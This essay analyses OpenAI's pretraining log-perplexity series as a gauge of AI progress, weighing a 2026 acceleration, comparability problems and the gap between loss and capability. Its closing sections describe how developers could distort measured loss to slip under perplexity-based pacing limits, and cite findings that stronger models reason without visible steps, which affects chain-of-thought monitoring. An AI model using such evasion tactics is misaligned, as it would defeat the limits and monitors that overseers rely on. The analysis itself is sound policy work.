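The series gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The table shows the main figures, as summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss $L$ into $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens.

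| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. A model with a loss of 0.76 on a 1,000-token file assigns the file a probability $e^{150}$ times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does. The better model could also compress the file into about 16% fewer bits, since a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode.

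Pachocki argues for loss on the basis of this link with compression. He thinks most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor (or, equivalently, a predictor) on a very large body of text. If he is right, the progress to track is in training better compressors. He thinks advances in pretraining could arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027, as they have in mathematics.

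The capabilities in the table are weaker evidence than the losses, because nobody had said beforehand what OpenAI's models would be able to do at a given loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this complaint in a remark quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is at least a forecast, though "transformative" is vague enough that people may disagree about whether the forecast came true.

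Pachocki also names four difficulties: losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any particular test of what a model can do, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go (listed in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

### A flat stretch and then a break

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's series for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left one internal OpenAI model out of the fit.

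The slower rate doesn't describe any particular year well. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Pretraining loss barely fell across most of the models that OpenAI released between 2023 and late 2025, so Raschka's reading of the chart, that pretraining is not plateauing, is right only for 2026. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore already reach a lower loss by training a larger model, and the flat stretch may partly reflect the size of the models it chose to release.

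In the formulas that developers use for forecasting, loss approaches a floor as compute grows. So if compute grows by the same factor every year, ordinary scaling should make loss fall by less each year, whereas a break would make it fall by more.

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the research it had accumulated and use computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but argues that any alternative has to be more convincing, and criticizes METR's analysis for leaving it out.

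The explanation fits the date of the break well. It also suggests that the new rate won't last, since a company can use up a backlog only once. At 0.156 a year, going from 0.76 to OpenAI's 0.68–0.70 window would take five or six months. Whether that forecast is reasonable depends almost entirely on whether the break was a one-time gain, and we can't tell that from a line through a few recent models.

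Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the old ones, the improvement came mostly from more compute, but if they lie below it, OpenAI has found better methods or data.

Even then, the unknown floor would make the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.1}$, where $C$ is compute. If the floor is 0.2, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes

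$$\left(\frac{0.91-0.2}{0.76-0.2}\right)^{10}\approx 11$$

times as much compute. If the floor is 0.5, it takes about 95 times as much. The same fall in loss could therefore represent a modest advance or an enormous one.

### When two losses are comparable

Two models' losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text, neither had trained on it, and they use the same tokenizer or their losses are converted to bits per byte. The models should also see the same amount of preceding text.

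The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model, meets these conditions about as closely as possible. On its main track, entrants start from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and train on eight H100 chips until the loss on held-out text from FineWeb reaches 3.28. The fastest entrant holds the record. The rules fix the training text, so entrants can't win by choosing data that resembles the held-out text.

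Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of about 31. Early records mostly used already published techniques, while a third of the later ones introduced new ideas. The third record, however, introduced Muon, a new method for updating the weights that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

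In this setting, "31 times faster to the same loss" is an unusually clear measure of progress, but it covers only one small model and one dataset, FineWeb. Some tricks that help at 124 million parameters may do nothing at 100 billion, and two years of tuning against a single target probably favours some that help only on FineWeb. The contest also doesn't test whether a model that reaches a loss of 3.28 today is as capable as one that reached it in 2024.

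One of the later records, for example, added a component that looks up each pair of neighbouring tokens in a table and feeds the result into every layer. The table should help a lot with common phrases, which make up much of any text. A model might therefore reach the target loss sooner without getting better at what people want from a language model, though nobody seems to have checked.

*Paloma* (Magnusson et al.) found that the most frequent strings in the vocabulary dominate the average loss. A calculation with OpenAI's figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose 80% of the tokens in a codebase are easy ones, such as brackets and indentation, with a loss of 0.2 each, and the other 20% are hard ones with a loss of 3.75. The average is 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. A later model could reach 0.76 by lowering the loss on the hard tokens from 3.75 to 3.0, or by lowering the loss on the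 easy tokens from 0.2 to almost zero without improving on the hard ones. The second would be a much less interesting achievement, but the published average would be the same in both cases.

Loss also depends on the kind of text. *Paloma* measures it separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, from individual Reddit communities to single programming languages. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, did unusually badly on many of these kinds of text. Measuring loss only on web text would have hidden those gaps. OpenAI's chart has the same limitation, since it covers only one company's code.

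### Objections to the chart

OpenAI changed tokenizers partway through the series, from cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k starting with GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of about 0.94 instead of 0.91. That difference is larger than a year's improvement at METR's slower rate.

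Without a correction, a change of this kind would make the newer models look worse than they are, so part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be an illusion. But a switch in 2024 can't explain a sudden improvement in 2026. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the series in bits per byte.

OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. This is less serious for comparing models because all 13 predicted the same files, so an unusually hard file raises the loss of all of them. A small sample is a bigger problem if it comes from only a few projects or one style of programming, because then a model could improve on it without improving much on code in general.

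The dataset is also private, which should keep it from leaking onto the web and into training data but prevents anyone outside OpenAI from repeating the measurement. Other companies can measure their models only on their own texts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published such a curve for Anthropic on 4 December 2026, and it also falls over time. Because the texts differ, the absolute levels of the two curves don't show which company is ahead. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that this is acceptable at first, because the path of loss within one family of models matters most.

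The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on a codebase more than it improves them in general. The premise is plausible, since Raschka gives the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that may bring further pretraining gains.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers the best available reply. He measured open models' loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly with each other, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used.

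This makes it less likely that measuring loss on code distorts the overall trend, but it doesn't rule out distortion in OpenAI's series. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and over that range a better model should predict nearly everything better. OpenAI's chart compares successive models from one company, which differ less. Losses on Ivanov's individual datasets did not always correlate as well, and Lourie and colleagues found a case where switching the held-out text from web pages to code reversed which training data looked better. OpenAI could test for distortion directly by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

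Ord has also suggested that the shape of the chart may be an artifact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely. The age of the files could produce such an artifact. If OpenAI collected them in late 2025, for example, the code would use the programming libraries and conventions of that time. Models built in 2026 would have been trained on plenty of similar public code, and earlier models on little or none, so loss would drop around the collection date even if pretraining had not improved. Files written partly by OpenAI's own models could have a similar effect. Testing all the models on code from several years would show whether either of these happened.

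### Whether equal loss means equal ability

If none of these objections holds and the series is accurate, it shows that OpenAI's base models have become much better at predicting code. They may or may not have become more capable to the same degree, and researchers have found evidence on both sides.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested about 30 open models from different organizations on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. They also measured how well the models compressed recent text matched to each area. In each area, average scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved, with a correlation of about −0.95 between score and bits per character.

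That relationship is very close, but it is between averages, across models that differ greatly in quality. It is close partly because the paper matched the text to the ability, comparing mathematics scores with compression of mathematical papers. OpenAI's loss on code should therefore be a good guide to performance in programming and a less certain one to performance in medicine or law.

Loss is also a good measure of progress when the models share their training data. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes trained on the same data mixture performed alike at equal loss. Perplexity also predicts how well a model does on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench with solved examples in its prompt, independently of model size.

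*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence against using pretraining loss as a measure of progress. The researchers trained models on simplified, artificially generated text until the loss reached its minimum. They could then change performance on other tasks without changing the loss by continuing to train, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm. Among models with the same loss, those that did better on other tasks were in flatter parts of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

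This proves that loss can't determine ability completely. It is weaker evidence about how closely the two are related in practice, because large models trained on real text never reach the minimum possible loss. Developers can still lower the loss of such a model, and doing so probably matters more than differences between models with the same loss.

Differences in training data are a more practical concern. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 to see whether the recipes or the datasets had contributed more to progress. They ruled out comparing the models by loss on a fixed text because the models had trained on different datasets. They used OLMES instead, which gave noisier results, and trained with several random seeds to compensate.

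At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs, better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These experiments are tiny by current standards, and the balance may be different in a frontier model. If it is similar, most of the recent progress in pretraining has come from better data, which is the kind of progress that loss on a fixed text measures least reliably. OpenAI has surely changed its training data many times since GPT-3.5.

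### Progress after pretraining

The most common objection to OpenAI's proposal is that loss leaves out post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

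Those scores are probably on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If so, the 22-point difference is more than a year's progress at the rate Epoch estimates for the best models, 16.6 points a year.

Around the middle or end of 2024, ECI began to rise about twice as fast. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread of short notes running since 2024, attributes this change to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models changed similarly about a year later. OpenAI's capabilities therefore accelerated while its loss was barely moving, and anyone following only the loss would have concluded that the company had stalled.

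Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the acceleration to several changes that occurred within a few months of each other: models that write out their reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and more compute spent on each answer. One of Epoch's four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

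Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens without any improvement in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear equation:

$$\text{ECI} = a + b\,L + c\,t$$

$L$ is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted to remove the effect of the tokenizer, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The constant $c$ is the yearly gain in ECI for models with equal loss, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

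Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%), so capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. Some of Ivanov's alternative analyses, such as using models from only one company, changed the estimate more than others did, but 52% was still within their margins of error.

This is the most useful single number in the debate, though it may be too low or too high. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the large one-time gain from introducing reasoning, which separates GPT-4o from o3. But $c$ includes anything that raised benchmark scores over time without lowering loss on ordinary text, which could include practice on test-like data. The ratio also compares a trend across all 19 models, including small ones, with a trend among only the best. Ivanov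 doubts that the result applies to closed models, especially if developers had to stop lowering their loss and put all their effort into post-training.

Loss is suited to measuring pretraining because it leaves out post-training, whereas a benchmark score for a finished model mixes the two stages. OpenAI adds that letting a model reason in writing does not lower its perplexity, so loss doesn't capture this skill either, though it has driven much of the recent progress. A pretraining loss curve therefore does not measure the progress of AI as a whole.

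### Why capability scores did not jump in 2026

The capability indices ECI and MCI show no break corresponding to the one in OpenAI's loss, though one might expect them to if pretraining really did speed up sevenfold in February 2026. METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Their hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

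Loss measures how well a model predicts each token without writing out any reasoning first. On a benchmark, a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers. An older model may make up for a weaker base by using those tokens well, while a newer model with a much better base may gain less from them. Capability scores could then stay on their old trend even as loss falls sharply.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, reports that models with lower base perplexity are better at reasoning without writing out their steps, which fits METR's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, tests that models must answer without written reasoning should show a break in 2026 even though ECI doesn't. If they don't show one either, the improvement in loss is more likely to be specific to OpenAI's code or to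 how the company measured it.

### Loss as a research tool and as a limit

Besides using loss to track progress, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A measure that tracks progress well can still be a poor basis for such limits.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, draws that distinction. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica describes two problems that Anthropic raises: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Ivanov's estimate is a rough measure of the first problem. If his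 trend continued under a limit, capability would still grow at about half its present rate.

A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. Ivanov and Larsen and colleagues use the same example, a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite.

An infinite loss would be obvious, but a smaller distortion would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer trained a model to give almost no probability to a few rare tokens that together make up one in 500 tokens of the test text, adding 20 nats to the loss on each. The average loss would rise by 20/500, or 0.04 nats, which would hide about three months of progress at the rate METR measured for 2026. A developer privately using loss to follow its own training run has no reason to do this, so the objection applies much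 more to shared limits and published comparisons than to everyday research.
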